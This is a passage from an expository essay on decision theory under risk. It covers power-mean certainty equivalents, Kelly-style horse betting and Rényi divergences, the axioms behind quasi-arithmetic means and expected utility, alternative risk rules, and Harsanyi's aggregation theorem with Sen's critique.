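If the prices are in proportion to the probabilities, the bracket equals 1 and she buys the same amount in every future. This is full insurance at a fair price, the best choice at every exponent below 1. The exponent affects her purchases only when prices are not in proportion to probabilities. *The State-Preference Approach* gives an example in which a person thinks one of two futures has a 75 per cent chance, while the market charges the same for both. By the formula above, she should hold nine times as much in the likelier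 future at p = 0.5, three times as much at 0 and about 1.7 times as much at −1.

Economists often quote an elasticity of substitution between consumption this year and consumption next year. Pennacchi derives 1/(1 − p) for this elasticity, which is also the expression for the elasticity between uncertain futures. The two are equal because his power utility uses one exponent for both risk and differences over time. A published estimate of substitution over time is therefore evidence about the exponent for uncertain futures only if a single exponent governs both.

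### Betting on horses as ordinary demand

The horse-race stakes given earlier come from a theorem by Bleuler and colleagues. Let the odds oᵢ be the amount that horse i returns for every 1 staked if it wins. At any exponent below 1, a gambler who stakes all her money should put on horse i a fraction proportional to

πᵢ^(1/(1−p)) · oᵢ^(p/(1−p))

These stakes are the demand formula in another form. To receive 1 dollar if a horse wins, the gambler must stake 1/o dollars on it, so 1/o is the price of a claim to 1 dollar in that future. *Economics of Disagreement* (Soklakov, 2018) relates odds to Arrow-Debreu prices in the same way. If horse i wins, the gambler receives her stake on it times its odds, which is proportional to (πᵢoᵢ)^(1/(1−p)). The ratio of her payoffs on any two horses is therefore the ratio of their probabilities divided by the ratio of their prices, with the whole quotient raised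 to the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−p).

In the earlier race, the chances are 0.6 and 0.4 and both horses pay 2, so the odds cancel and the split depends only on the chances. At p = 0.5 the elasticity is 2, so the gambler squares the chances to get 0.36 and 0.16 and puts 0.36/0.52, or 69 per cent, on the favourite. At p = −1 she takes square roots instead and puts 55 per cent on the favourite. The table also shows what the race is worth to her, as a certainty equivalent per dollar staked, and how she should split her stake if the bookmaker changes the odds to 1.5 on the favourite and 3 on the outsider.

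| Exponent p | Elasticity of substitution | Stake on favourite, both horses paying 2 | Worth of that race per dollar | Stake on favourite, horses paying 1.5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 100% | 1.200 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% | 1.040 | 53% |
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 1.020 | 60% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 55% | 1.010 | 63% |
| −∞ | 0 | 50% | 1.000 | 67% |

The new odds raise the price of a dollar on the favourite from 50 to 67 cents. Gamblers with positive exponents move money away from the favourite because it has become more expensive. Those with negative exponents spend more on it, because they care most about not being left short if it wins, and that protection now costs more. At p = 0 the two effects cancel and the stakes stay equal to the chances of winning, so a Kelly gambler who stakes everything can ignore the odds. Pennacchi describes the same balance in saving, where a higher interest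 rate makes people save more if their elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1.

Exponents close to 1 also make the stakes very sensitive to the estimated probabilities. At p = 0.9 the elasticity is 10. With odds of 2 on both horses, a gambler who thinks the first horse has a 55 per cent chance puts 88 per cent of her money on it. If she revises the chance to 45 per cent, she puts only 12 per cent on it. At p = 0 the same revision moves her stake from 55 to 45 per cent. A high exponent may therefore magnify the errors in rough estimates, which is a practical reason for caution even for someone who doesn't object to risk as such.

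### What the race is worth

The theorem also separates the value of the race into three parts. They use the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. For lists P and Q and a positive order α other than 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = ln(P₁^α Q₁^(1−α) + … + Pₘ^α Qₘ^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2020), in *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting*, list its basic properties. It is zero only when the two lists are the same, and it never falls as the order rises. For any exponent below 1 other than 0, the logarithm of the gambler's power mean equals

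ln c + D_(1/(1−p))(π‖r) − D_(1−p)(g‖b)

Here c depends only on the odds. It is the amount per dollar that she is sure to get back if she spreads her money so that every horse returns the same amount. If both horses pay 2, c is 1 and the odds are fair. If both pay 1.9, c is 0.95, and the bookmaker keeps 5 cents of every dollar.

The middle term compares the real chances, π, with the chances implied by the odds, r. It is the most the gambler can gain from the bookmaker's mistakes. If the odds match the real chances, she can gain nothing, and at any exponent below 1 her best plan is to stake in proportion to the chances and take c for certain. In the example, the odds imply 50 per cent for each horse. At p = 0.5 the order is 2, so the divergence is the logarithm of 0.36/0.5 + 0.16/0.5. That sum is 1.04, the worth in the table.

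The last term measures how much she loses by staking badly. It compares her actual stakes, b, with the best stakes for her exponent, g. For example, if a gambler with an exponent of −1 copies the Kelly stakes of 60 and 40 per cent, she gets back 1.20 or 0.80. The harmonic mean of these is 1, so by her own standard she gains nothing from the race. A Kelly gambler who copies the 69 per cent stake gains only about 0.1 per cent, when 2 per cent was available.

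The order of the first divergence, 1/(1 − p), is the elasticity of substitution, and the order of the second, 1 − p, is relative risk aversion. Someone with a higher elasticity gains more from a mistake in the odds because she moves more of her money to the future that the bookmaker has underpriced.

Soklakov uses a similar formula to express disagreements as rates of return. In his example, a scientist, Maggie, sells claims on the result of an experiment at prices that match her own probabilities. Her colleague Bob has different probabilities and buys the claims that suit him best. He expects a return of between 4.8 and 6.9 per cent per experiment, depending on where his risk aversion falls in the range from 1 to 2.5 that Soklakov infers from stock market data. This return is the expected growth of his money rather than his certainty equivalent, so it is highest at p = 0 and falls on either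 side. In the two-horse race, it is about 2 per cent at p = 0, 1.5 per cent at p = −1 and 0.1 per cent at p = 0.5.

Bob's return also depends on his estimate being right, as Soklakov acknowledges. If the two horses are equally likely to win, a gambler who believes that one has a 60 per cent chance and keeps betting loses nearly 8 per cent a race in the long run at p = 0.5, about 2 per cent at p = 0 and about half a per cent at p = −1. A lower exponent reduces the gambler's losses when he is wrong, as well as his gains when the bookmaker is wrong.

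### Keeping money back and using tips

Bookmakers rarely offer fair odds, and gamblers need not bet all their money. Bleuler and colleagues prove that when c is below 1, anyone with an exponent below 1 should hold some money back. With both horses paying 2, holding money back makes no difference, because staking 60 per cent on the favourite and 40 per cent on the outsider has the same result as staking 20 per cent on the favourite and keeping 80 per cent. If both pay 1.9, the outsider is no longer worth backing, and the best stake on the favourite is about 30 per cent at p = 0.5, 16 per cent at 0 and 8 per cent at −1. At fair odds the net stakes were 38, 20 and 10 per cent, so a 5 per cent margin reduces all three by about a fifth.

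The theorem also extends to a gambler who learns something before she bets. Suppose that each horse has an even chance of winning and pays twice the stake, and that a tipster names the winner 60 per cent of the time. Without the tip, the race is worth exactly the stake at every exponent up to 1. With it, she faces the 60–40 race from the table, whichever horse he names. The tip is worth 20 per cent of her stake at p = 1, 4 per cent at 0.5, 2 per cent at 0 and 1 per cent at −1. At minus infinity it is worth nothing, because it changes the probabilities without ruling out either horse. A person who judges by the worst case would have no reason to pay for the tip, or for any evidence that leaves the worst case possible.

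The choice of exponent can matter less over many races than these examples suggest. For a long series of independent races with the same chances, Bleuler and colleagues construct a strategy that asymptotically maximises the gambler's objective for every set of winning probabilities and every exponent, without using either as an input. The strategy needs many similar races to learn from, so it is little help with a decision made only once.

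### Several goods at risk in the same race

Later work extends the theorem to other settings. Ducuara and Skrzypczyk (2021), in *Characterisation of quantum betting tasks in terms of Arimoto mutual information*, replace the horses with states of a quantum system, which the gambler can measure before betting. Ducuara, Haapasalo and Takakura (2026), in *Multivariate Rényi divergences characterise betting games with multiple lotteries*, return to a single race but add several bookmakers, each paying in a different good. The gambler has a separate level of risk aversion for each good. She values the whole set of bets at the amount she would find equally satisfactory if she received that much of every good for certain.

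The main result is that, with fair odds and the best possible stakes, the logarithm of the gambler's certainty equivalent equals a divergence that compares the real chances with all the bookmakers' implied chances at once. The divergence in the original theorem had a single order, determined by one exponent, whereas this one has an order for each list of chances, and these orders together encode the gambler's risk aversion towards each good.

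Suppose that two bookmakers both offer odds of 2 on each horse in the 60–40 race, and that the gambler has a relative risk aversion of 2 for each good, or an exponent of −1. With one bookmaker, she would put 55 per cent on the favourite. With two, she should put about 53 per cent on it with each of them, because both bets depend on the same race and a bad result would leave her short of both goods at once. The exponents add, so she should bet as if she had one good and an exponent of −2.

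The theorem holds when relative risk aversion is at least 1 for every good, or when it lies between 0 and 1 for every good and the corresponding exponents sum to less than 1. It does not cover a gambler who is bolder than the Kelly rule with one good and more cautious with another. Ducuara and colleagues interpret this restriction as requiring the gambler to be consistent, treating all the lotteries alike.

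The restriction also has a more basic reason. The formula takes the expectation of a product of powers of the goods, then takes a root determined by the sum of the exponents. If the exponents are 0.5 and −1, their sum is negative, so the root reverses the order and more of the first good lowers the certainty equivalent. The exponents also determine how much each good matters when nothing is uncertain. With exponents of −1 and −2, the second good gets twice the weight of the first, so making the gambler more cautious about a good also makes that good more important to her. Setting caution and importance separately, for money and health say, requires a different formula.

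## What a power mean assumes, and which rules drop each assumption

Someone who dislikes the rates at which a power mean trades off one future against another can change the exponent or use a rule that isn't a power mean. To see what she would give up by using another rule, we can start from conditions that an average might reasonably meet and ask which formulas satisfy them.

### Conditions that force the formula

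In 1929 the Italian geometer Chisini defined a mean as the single number that can replace every entry in a list without changing some chosen total. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, illustrate this with a population that grows by 1.2, 0.2 and 0.8 per cent in three successive years. Growth factors multiply, so their geometric mean gives the mean growth rate, about 0.73 per cent. The definition is too loose, because it allows some "means" to fall outside the range of the numbers.

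Kolmogorov and Nagumo, working independently, published stricter conditions in 1930. Marichal (1998), in *On an axiomatization of the quasi-arithmetic mean values without the symmetry axiom*, sets them out. The mean must vary continuously with the entries, ignore their order, rise whenever any entry rises, and equal x when every entry is x. It must also stay the same when each member of a group of entries changes to the group's own mean. An average of lists of every length meets all these conditions exactly when it has the form

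M = f⁻¹( [f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)] / n )

for some continuous function f that always rises or always falls. Taking f(x) = x gives the arithmetic mean, ln x the geometric mean and 1/x the harmonic mean.

The replacement condition is the most restrictive. It requires the overall mean to stay the same when every value in a group is replaced by the group's mean. For example, the geometric mean of 1, 4, 2 and 8 is about 2.83, and it stays the same when 1 and 4 are each replaced by their geometric mean, 2. The median fails this condition. The median of 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 is 8, but it falls to 2 when 1, 2 and 9 are each replaced by their median, 2. For uncertain options, replacement means that a person can work out what one part of an option is worth, substitute that number for the part, and ignore the details.

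De Finetti extended the theorem from lists to probability distributions in 1931. His version assumes that if two options have the same mean, replacing one with the other inside a larger option, at the same probability, leaves the larger option's mean unchanged. It also assumes that a sure outcome is its own mean and that moving probability to better outcomes raises the mean. Under these assumptions, the mean must have the form f⁻¹(E[f(x)]), where E is the probability-weighted average. The function f is fixed except for its zero and its unit.

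The coin that turns a dollar into 1.50 or 0.60 illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose the low outcome is 0.50 dollars and the high outcome is 2 dollars. For each amount x between them, let f(x) be the chance of getting 2 rather than 0.50 that makes a gamble exactly as good as getting x for sure. At an exponent of 0, f(1.50) is 79.2 per cent and f(0.60) is 13.2 per cent. Replacing each outcome of the coin with its matching gamble leaves only 0.50 and 2 as possible outcomes, and the overall chance of 2 is the average of the two chances, 46.2 per cent. The sure amount that matches that chance is 0.949, the coin's geometric mean.

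None of this determines which function f to use. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *What Does the "Mean" Really Mean?*, see this as the weakness of the result, because Kolmogorov and Nagumo proved that a suitable function exists but said little, if anything, about what it should be.

### Why scaling leaves only powers

A further condition narrows the choice sharply. If multiplying every outcome by k must multiply the mean by k, then, as de Finetti proved, f can only be a power or a logarithm. The reason is that f(kx) must now produce the same mean as f(x). Since f is fixed apart from its zero and unit, f(kx) = A·f(x) + B, where A and B may depend on k but not on x. If f is smooth, differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

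k·f′(kx) = A·f′(x)

The ratio f′(kx)/f′(x) is therefore the same at every x. Only power functions have this property, so f′(x) is proportional to x^(p−1), and f is xᵖ, or ln x when p = 0.

The scaling condition requires a person to give the same verdict on gambling half their wealth at given odds whether they have 10,000 dollars or 10 million. Many sensible people would treat the two gambles differently, and they could do so while meeting every other condition above. Scaling therefore looks more like a convenient simplification than a requirement of rationality. It doesn't follow from the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on whether somebody counts in dollars or cents, because a person using some other f can satisfy that principle by converting its constants along with the money.

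### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences between options instead of means. Their four axioms still correspond closely to the conditions above.

| Axiom | In plain words | Counterpart for a mean |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent | Every option has a mean |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Means are numbers, so their order has no loops |
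| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some chance of A and otherwise C is exactly as good as B | The matching chance f(x) exists |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of any C doesn't change which is better | Replacement, together with the rule that improvements raise the mean |

*Utility and Means in the 1930s* (Muliere and Parmigiani, 1993) argues that the early work on means anticipated key ideas in the modern theory of rational choice. The later theorem is more general in that its outcomes need not be numbers. It also has no scaling condition, so its axioms allow every finite exponent, provided no outcome is zero, and many utility functions that match no power mean. The axioms give anyone who finds them convincing a reason to reject the minimum, but no reason to prefer an exponent of 1 for money to 0 or −1.

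The minimum satisfies completeness and transitivity but violates continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, for some probability, a gamble that pays either 1.50 or 0.60 is exactly as good as 1 for certain. Under the minimum, the gamble is worth 0.60 unless 1.50 is certain, in which case it is worth 1.50, so no probability makes it worth 1. Independence fails because 1.50 for certain is better than 1 for certain, but the two become equally good when each is given a 50% chance of being replaced by 0.60.

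The minimum still satisfies replacement, because changing every member of a group to the group's own minimum never alters the overall minimum. It breaks only one of Kolmogorov and Nagumo's conditions, that the mean must rise whenever any entry rises. Marichal notes that if the mean is only required not to fall when an entry rises, the family also includes the minimum and the maximum. The argument about the minimum can therefore focus on whether an improvement outside the worst future should count for anything.

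### Constant shifts in place of scale

Suppose someone wants a different invariance: adding the same amount to every outcome should add that amount to the mean. The argument about f(kx) then applies to f(x + k), and it leaves only straight lines and exponentials. The cautious version, which economists call the exponential or entropic certainty equivalent, is

K = −(1/α) · ln E[e^(−αx)]

where a larger α means more caution. Expected value is the limit as α goes to 0, and it is the only mean of the form f⁻¹(E[f(x)]) that both scales and shifts.

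With α at 1 per dollar, the toss is worth 95.2 cents to a player who starts with a dollar, so she refuses it. If she starts with 10 cents, she ends up with 15 cents or 6, which is worth about 10.4 cents to her, so she accepts. If she starts with 10 dollars, she ends up with 15 dollars or 6, which is worth 6.69 dollars to her, so she refuses. She accepts when her stake is below about 50 cents and refuses when it is above that.

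This rule avoids two difficulties of a power mean. It needs no natural zero, so debts and lives of suffering can be counted as negative numbers. Its ranking of options also doesn't depend on a background that the choice leaves unaffected. Harwood's captain could disregard the other fleet, even without knowing its fate, as long as that fate didn't depend on his rescue attempt. For independent quantities, the expectation of the exponential of a sum is the product of the expectations of their exponentials, so the background adds the same amount to the value of both his options.

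The same property makes it a poor guide to money over a wide range. A millionaire with α at 1 per dollar would refuse to stake even one dollar on the coin. If she lowered α to 1 per 100,000 dollars, she would take small bets but refuse to stake 100,000 dollars on the coin, whether she owned 100,000 or 100 million.

*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows that among certainty equivalents that add up across independent gambles, only the exponential kind, with expected value as its limiting case, satisfies the independence axiom. The axiom excludes some rules that average a cautious exponential certainty equivalent with a bold one. The proof compares a sure payoff of 1 with a 1-in-k chance of k. As k grows, the gamble's cautious certainty equivalent approaches zero, while its bold one grows without limit. Mixing both options with a large enough sure prize can then reverse their order.

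### Giving up independence

Expected utility can also be built from the bottom up, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains. Start with the worst outcome's utility, then add each step up to the next-best outcome, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. Rank-dependent theories keep this structure but change the weights on the steps. In the version that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, called risk-weighted expected utility, a function r of the chance replaces the chance itself. For two outcomes, with utility equal to money, the value is

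x₁ + r(chance of x₂) · (x₂ − x₁)

where x₁ is the worse outcome. If r squares the chance, the coin is worth 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.90, or 82.5 cents, and the gambler refuses it although every dollar matters equally to her. She would accept if r gave an even chance a weight above 4/9.

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak treats decision theory as a theory of instrumental rationality, meaning consistency between a person's ends and the means she takes to them. Buchak thinks it is partly up to the person how much weight to put on the worse possibilities. When utility equals money, her rule both scales and shifts, so it can be cautious without needing a zero or a constant like α.

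This gambler's rule violates replacement. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets 82.5 cents for certain or a second toss that pays 150 or 60 cents. She values each of these at 82.5 cents. But the combined lottery gives her a quarter chance of 60 cents, a half chance of 82.5 cents and a quarter chance of 150 cents, which she values at only about 76.9 cents. She would pay more than five cents to avoid a lottery between two things she considers equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that people who depart from expected utility will over time either be inconsistent or stop judging options by their consequences alone. Defenders of rival rules answer that their own rule escapes the objection, or that it's acceptable to violate the principle behind it.

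Observed behaviour sometimes violates independence too. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet 100 dollars on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". A yellow ball pays the same on both bets within each pair, so it shouldn't affect either choice according to the sure-thing principle, the version of independence for events without given probabilities. No exponent can fit both choices, because the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the reverse.

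Choquet expected utility, a rank-dependent rule, does fit this pattern, because its weights need not add up like probabilities. Suppose black alone and yellow alone each get a weight of 1/9, "red or yellow" gets 4/9, and the known chances keep their usual values of 1/3 and 2/3. Then the bets on red, black, "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" are worth 1/3, 1/9, 4/9 and 2/3 of the prize. This is good evidence about how people treat unknown probabilities, but weaker evidence about whether someone who has usable probabilities should average with them.

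### Averaging only the worst tail

Conditional value at risk is the average outcome in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 5 per cent, and it ignores the rest. If we average over the worst half, the coin is worth 60 cents, because that half contains only tails. The worst 80 per cent contains all the tails and three fifths of the heads, so the coin is worth (0.5 × $0.60 + 0.3 × $1.50)/0.8, or 93.75 cents. At 90 per cent it is worth exactly a dollar.

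As the tail widens from almost nothing to all outcomes, the rule moves from the minimum to expected value. A power mean also connects these two, but it behaves differently in between. With a tail of one half, raising the payoff on heads from 1.50 to 1,500 dollars doesn't change the rule's value, whereas it would raise a power mean with any finite exponent. Unlike the minimum, the rule does respond to probabilities. If the chance of tails falls to 10 per cent, the average over the worst half rises to 1.32 dollars.

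This rule and the exponential one are both optimized certainty equivalents. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) gives axioms for this family. Each rule's value is the largest total that can be reached by splitting the outcome into a sure amount and an uncertain remainder, then adding the expected utility of the remainder to the sure amount. A constant added to every outcome goes into the sure amount.

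The table compares the rules. Its last column gives the value of the coin to somebody with one dollar.

| Rule | Scales | Shifts | Replacement holds | Every improvement counts | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.05 |
| Geometric mean | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.949 |
| Exponential, α = 1 per dollar | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.952 |
| Rank-dependent, squared chances | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.825 |
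| Average of the worst 80 per cent | yes | yes | no | no | 0.938 |
| Minimum | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.60 |

Only expected value has all four properties, which is an argument for it that doesn't depend on repeated bets. But that argument works only for people who want all four, and the case for shifting is weak for money, since losing 500 dollars matters more to somebody who has 600 than to somebody who has far more.

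### Does a geometric maximiser just have logarithmic utility?

Maximising the geometric mean of money leads to the same choices as maximising the expected logarithm of money. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, proves a more general version. Let M_f[V] = f⁻¹(E[f(V)]), where f is continuous and strictly increasing. Given any V, define U = f(V). Then M_f[V] = f⁻¹(E[U]), and since f⁻¹ preserves order, the option with the highest M_f[V] also has the highest expected U. Conversely, given a utility function U whose values lie in the range of f, define V = f⁻¹(U). Then f(V) = U, so maximising expected U also maximises M_f[V].

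Anyone who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms maximises the geometric mean of something. For example, someone who maximises expected dollars also maximises the geometric mean of e raised to the number of dollars. We therefore can't infer anything about behaviour from a power mean's exponent without knowing which quantity is being averaged.

StrivingForLegibility also reads the equivalence as an impossibility result. A group may prefer tossing a coin for a prize to handing it to one member, because the toss is fairer. No single mean of this kind can represent such a preference, so replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric one doesn't help. (Mixing two means can, which matters mainly for choices on behalf of several people.)

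Harwood accepts the mathematics but denies that it settles what the geometric maximiser is doing. He imagines two agents who agree on the utility of every possible state of the world. They act identically when nothing is uncertain, but under uncertainty one maximises the arithmetic mean of utility and the other maximises the geometric mean. He thinks the second agent has the same utility function as the first and differs only in her rule for handling uncertainty. He also finds it odd to describe someone who maximises the geometric mean of logarithmic utility as maximising the expected logarithm of a logarithm. In his view, anyone who describes her this way is assuming that all behaviour must maximise an arithmetic mean.

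The reply is fair, but the agents' identical behaviour under certainty is not enough to support it. Choices between certain outcomes reveal only how an agent ranks them. Utilities of 1, 2 and 4 give the same ranking as their logarithms, but the step from 2 to 4 is twice the step from 1 to 2 on the original scale and equal to it on the logarithmic scale. To show that the two agents agree about utility, and not just about rank, we need some fact about the size of the steps.

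There is an old dispute about whether such facts exist. Formalists, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term, think a utility function is only a convenient way to represent preferences. If they are right, Harwood's agents have different utilities by definition. Psychological realists think utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, and some of them allow evidence from outside a person's preferences, including introspection.

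Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, describe what could separate the two views. They add a second good, a yardstick, that a person can trade for money. If she ranks sure outcomes by f(m) + y, where m is money and y is the amount of the yardstick, then f measures the value of money without reference to risk. They also require that the amount of the yardstick never changes her preferences between gambles over money. Under the usual axioms, her utility for money must then be g(f(m)), where g is linear or exponential. This is the shift condition again, applied to value instead of money, and the constant in g measures her attitude to pure risk.

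Suppose two gamblers, Ann and Beth, both use the geometric mean for money when they have no free time to trade, so they make the same choices between gambles over money alone. Ann would give up one hour of free time to go from $1,000 to $2,000, and one more hour to go from $2,000 to $4,000. She values money logarithmically and takes the arithmetic mean of value. Beth would give up one hour for the first step and two for the second. She values money in proportion to its amount and takes the geometric mean of value, like Harwood's second agent.

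Extra free time can change Beth's choice but not Ann's. Suppose each has 1,000 dollars to put on the coin. With no spare hours, both refuse. With two spare hours each, Ann still refuses, but Beth now counts the equivalent of 3,000 dollars. The coin puts only a third of that at stake, so she accepts. Beth therefore fails Alaoui and Penta's second requirement. Under their conditions, anyone who follows the Kelly rule at every level of wealth must be like Ann, because the logarithm has no upper or lower limit and an exponential g always has one or the other. That supports Bernoulli's reading of the rule, but only for people whose willingness to gamble does not depend on what else they have, and Harwood rejects that kind of independence.

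Evidence of this sort is hard to collect. Alaoui and Penta suggest studying profit-maximising firms, for which money itself can serve as the measure of value, or finding a commodity that comes close to the ideal yardstick for individuals. Other options are to assume particular shapes for f and g and estimate them, or to compare one person's risk-taking across several areas of life. They concede that anyone who thinks the marginal value of money is a meaningless notion can dismiss the whole exercise. For that person, "geometric mean" and "logarithmic utility" are two notations for the same choices, and an argument about the exponent can only be about which gambles over money or lives to accept.

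## Using the arithmetic mean, or expected value

With an exponent of 1, a unit counts the same in any two equally likely futures. How reasonable that is depends on what the units measure. Suppose a woman can exchange her $40,000 for an even chance of $10,000 or $90,000, and her welfare is the square root of her money in dollars. The exchange raises her expected money to $50,000 but leaves her expected welfare unchanged at 200.

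People who recommend expected value may mean that money should count in proportion to its amount, in which case she should accept. They may mean that welfare should count in proportion to its amount, in which case the two options are equally good. Or they may mean only that she should maximise the expectation of a utility function inferred from her other choices about risk. If that function is the logarithm of money, she should refuse, because the geometric mean of the gamble is 30,000 dollars. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, distinguishes the last claim by calling it expected utility theory, which allows utility to be any increasing function of value.

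Maximising expected money is hard to defend when the sums are large. The rule of maximising expected utility follows from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but they do not imply any particular exponent. The dispute is mainly about welfare. Linear utilitarianism ranks options by the expected sum of everyone's welfare, with no extra weight on bad futures. On this view, if all the lives at stake are equally good, a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people is as good as saving ten for certain.

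### Pooling independent gambles

A common argument for expected value is that it works well over many gambles. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent gambles will very probably be close to their expected value. In one version that Harwood gives, a large group of people each take the same gamble once and share the proceeds equally, so nobody has to wait for the results to average out.

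The coin that turns a dollar into $1.50 or $0.60 shows how few people need to pool their bets before they should accept. The bet is worth 94.9 cents to one person who uses the geometric mean, so she refuses. If two people toss separately and share the results equally, each has a quarter chance of $1.50, a half chance of $1.05 and a quarter chance of $0.60, which is worth 99.8 cents. With three people, the bet is worth $1.016 to each, and they should accept. With an exponent of −1, five people are needed before they should accept. In a pool of 1,000, the chance that each person gets back less than a dollar is about 1 in 4,500.

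In a large enough pool of gambles, the exponent hardly matters, so expected value is a good guide even for people with very different exponents. That doesn't show that the exponent should be 1. The minimum is the exception, because it depends only on the worst case, in which every toss lands tails.

The gambles also have to be independent, and people have to share the results. If all 1,000 people bet on the same toss, they each end up with 1.50 or 0.60, just as one person would. If they toss separately but keep their own winnings, about half end up with 0.60. Harwood thinks an imaginary pool can still show the general tendencies of a gamble. That may be so, but it doesn't compensate anyone who has lost 40 cents.

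One person can get a similar result by repeating a gamble with the same stake each time. According to Harwood, the proof assumes that her wealth can fall below zero without bankrupting her for good. If the stake rises and falls with her wealth, repetition favours the geometric mean instead.

A lifetime also doesn't contain enough gambles to average out very unlikely prizes. Someone who took a one-in-a-million gamble every day for 70 years would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of ever winning. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that because people live only once, they have good reason not to maximise expected value. Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life but less so for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, and it could be a good policy for all of them to maximise expected value. He admits this isn't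 decisive, because a person may care how much good she actually does.

### Stakes that are small compared with the total

The earlier formula for small stakes implies that expected value is also a good approximation when a gamble can change the total only slightly. To derive it, let w be the starting total and write each outcome as w(1 + r), where r is the proportional gain or loss. For small r, a Taylor expansion gives

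(1 + r)ᵖ ≈ 1 + pr − p(1 − p)r²/2

Averaging over the futures replaces r and r² with their expected values. Taking the p-th root and again dropping everything smaller than the squares gives

Mₚ ≈ w[1 + m − (1 − p)v/2]

where m is the mean of r and v is its variance. The exponent appears only in the last term, which is the deduction for risk from earlier. Cutting the stake to a tenth cuts m to a tenth but v to a hundredth, so disagreement about the exponent shrinks much faster than the expected gain.

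The table gives the exact change in certainty equivalent, in dollars, for a person who has 1,000 dollars and bets part of it on the coin.

| Stake | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 | p = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +50.00 | −51.32 | −142.86 | −357 |
| 100 | +5.00 | +3.99 | +2.99 | −5.72 |
| 10 | +0.50 | +0.49 | +0.48 | +0.39 |

For the 10-dollar stake, the approximation matches every figure in the row to the nearest cent. The largest acceptable stake is half the total at p = 0 and a quarter at p = −1.

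A gamble can be large even if its price is low. Suppose the same person can pay a dollar for a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a billion dollars. The ticket has an expected value of 10 dollars, but at p = 0 it is worth about a seventieth of a cent to her. The approximation fails here because the prize is a million times her total. It also fails for bets that look small individually but depend on the same event. For example, a hundred stakes of 10 dollars on one toss amount to a single stake of 1,000 dollars.

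### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Pooling and small stakes are reasons to use expected value whatever one's exponent is. John Harsanyi gave an argument for the sum itself in his 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his theorem for a fixed group of people and for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. It has three premises:

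1. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries as better or worse for that person satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking goes by the expected sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, provided that we choose each person's scale suitably.

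To see why, let W be the overall utility of an outcome. By the third premise, outcomes that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so W depends only on the list of people's utilities. Suppose a fair coin decides between outcomes A and B, and another outcome C gives each person the average of their utilities in A and B. C is as good as the coin toss for each person, so it must be as good overall. By the first premise, the toss is worth the average of W(A) and W(B), so W(C) must equal that average. The same reasoning works for other probabilities, so W must be a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant.

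The weights are positive but need not be equal. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, points out that classical utilitarianism always weights people equally, so deriving it requires a further assumption. Doubling the numbers on one person's utility scale halves the weight that person needs, so equal weights have no meaning until we can compare utility between people.

Even so, the theorem is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an exponent below 1 for total welfare. Suppose that two people judge their own prospects by expected welfare. They can have 4 units each for certain, or toss a coin that gives them either 9 each or 1 each. Both prefer the toss, because its expected value is 5 each. A planner who uses the geometric mean of total welfare compares a certain total of 8 with the square root of 18 × 2, which is 6, and refuses the toss. A planner who is more cautious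 than everyone she is planning for will sometimes overrule all of them.

Harsanyi's premises allow a planner to respect people's own caution but not to add more. If the two people used the geometric mean for their own welfare, each would value the toss at 3 and prefer the sure 4. A planner who added up their utilities, which would then be logarithms of welfare, would agree with them.

### Does the theorem establish utilitarianism?

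Harsanyi thought his theorem supplied the missing justification for adding up people's well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem represent preferences between lotteries and need not measure well-being. For example, suppose people are cautious about well-being itself, so that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives two people 100 and 0 units of well-being, and another gives them 36 each. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is higher for the second policy, by 12 to 10, but a utilitarian should prefer the first because its total well-being is higher, by 100 to 72.

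Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen considered Harsanyi's result "primarily a representation theorem", and that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's criticism without examining it further. John Weymark later formalized the criticism. He argued that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is ordinal, meaning it only ranks lotteries, whereas Harsanyi needs cardinal utility, in which the sizes of differences also mean something. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, which John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed out. But he doubts that this feature gives Harsanyi's conclusion the normative support it needs.

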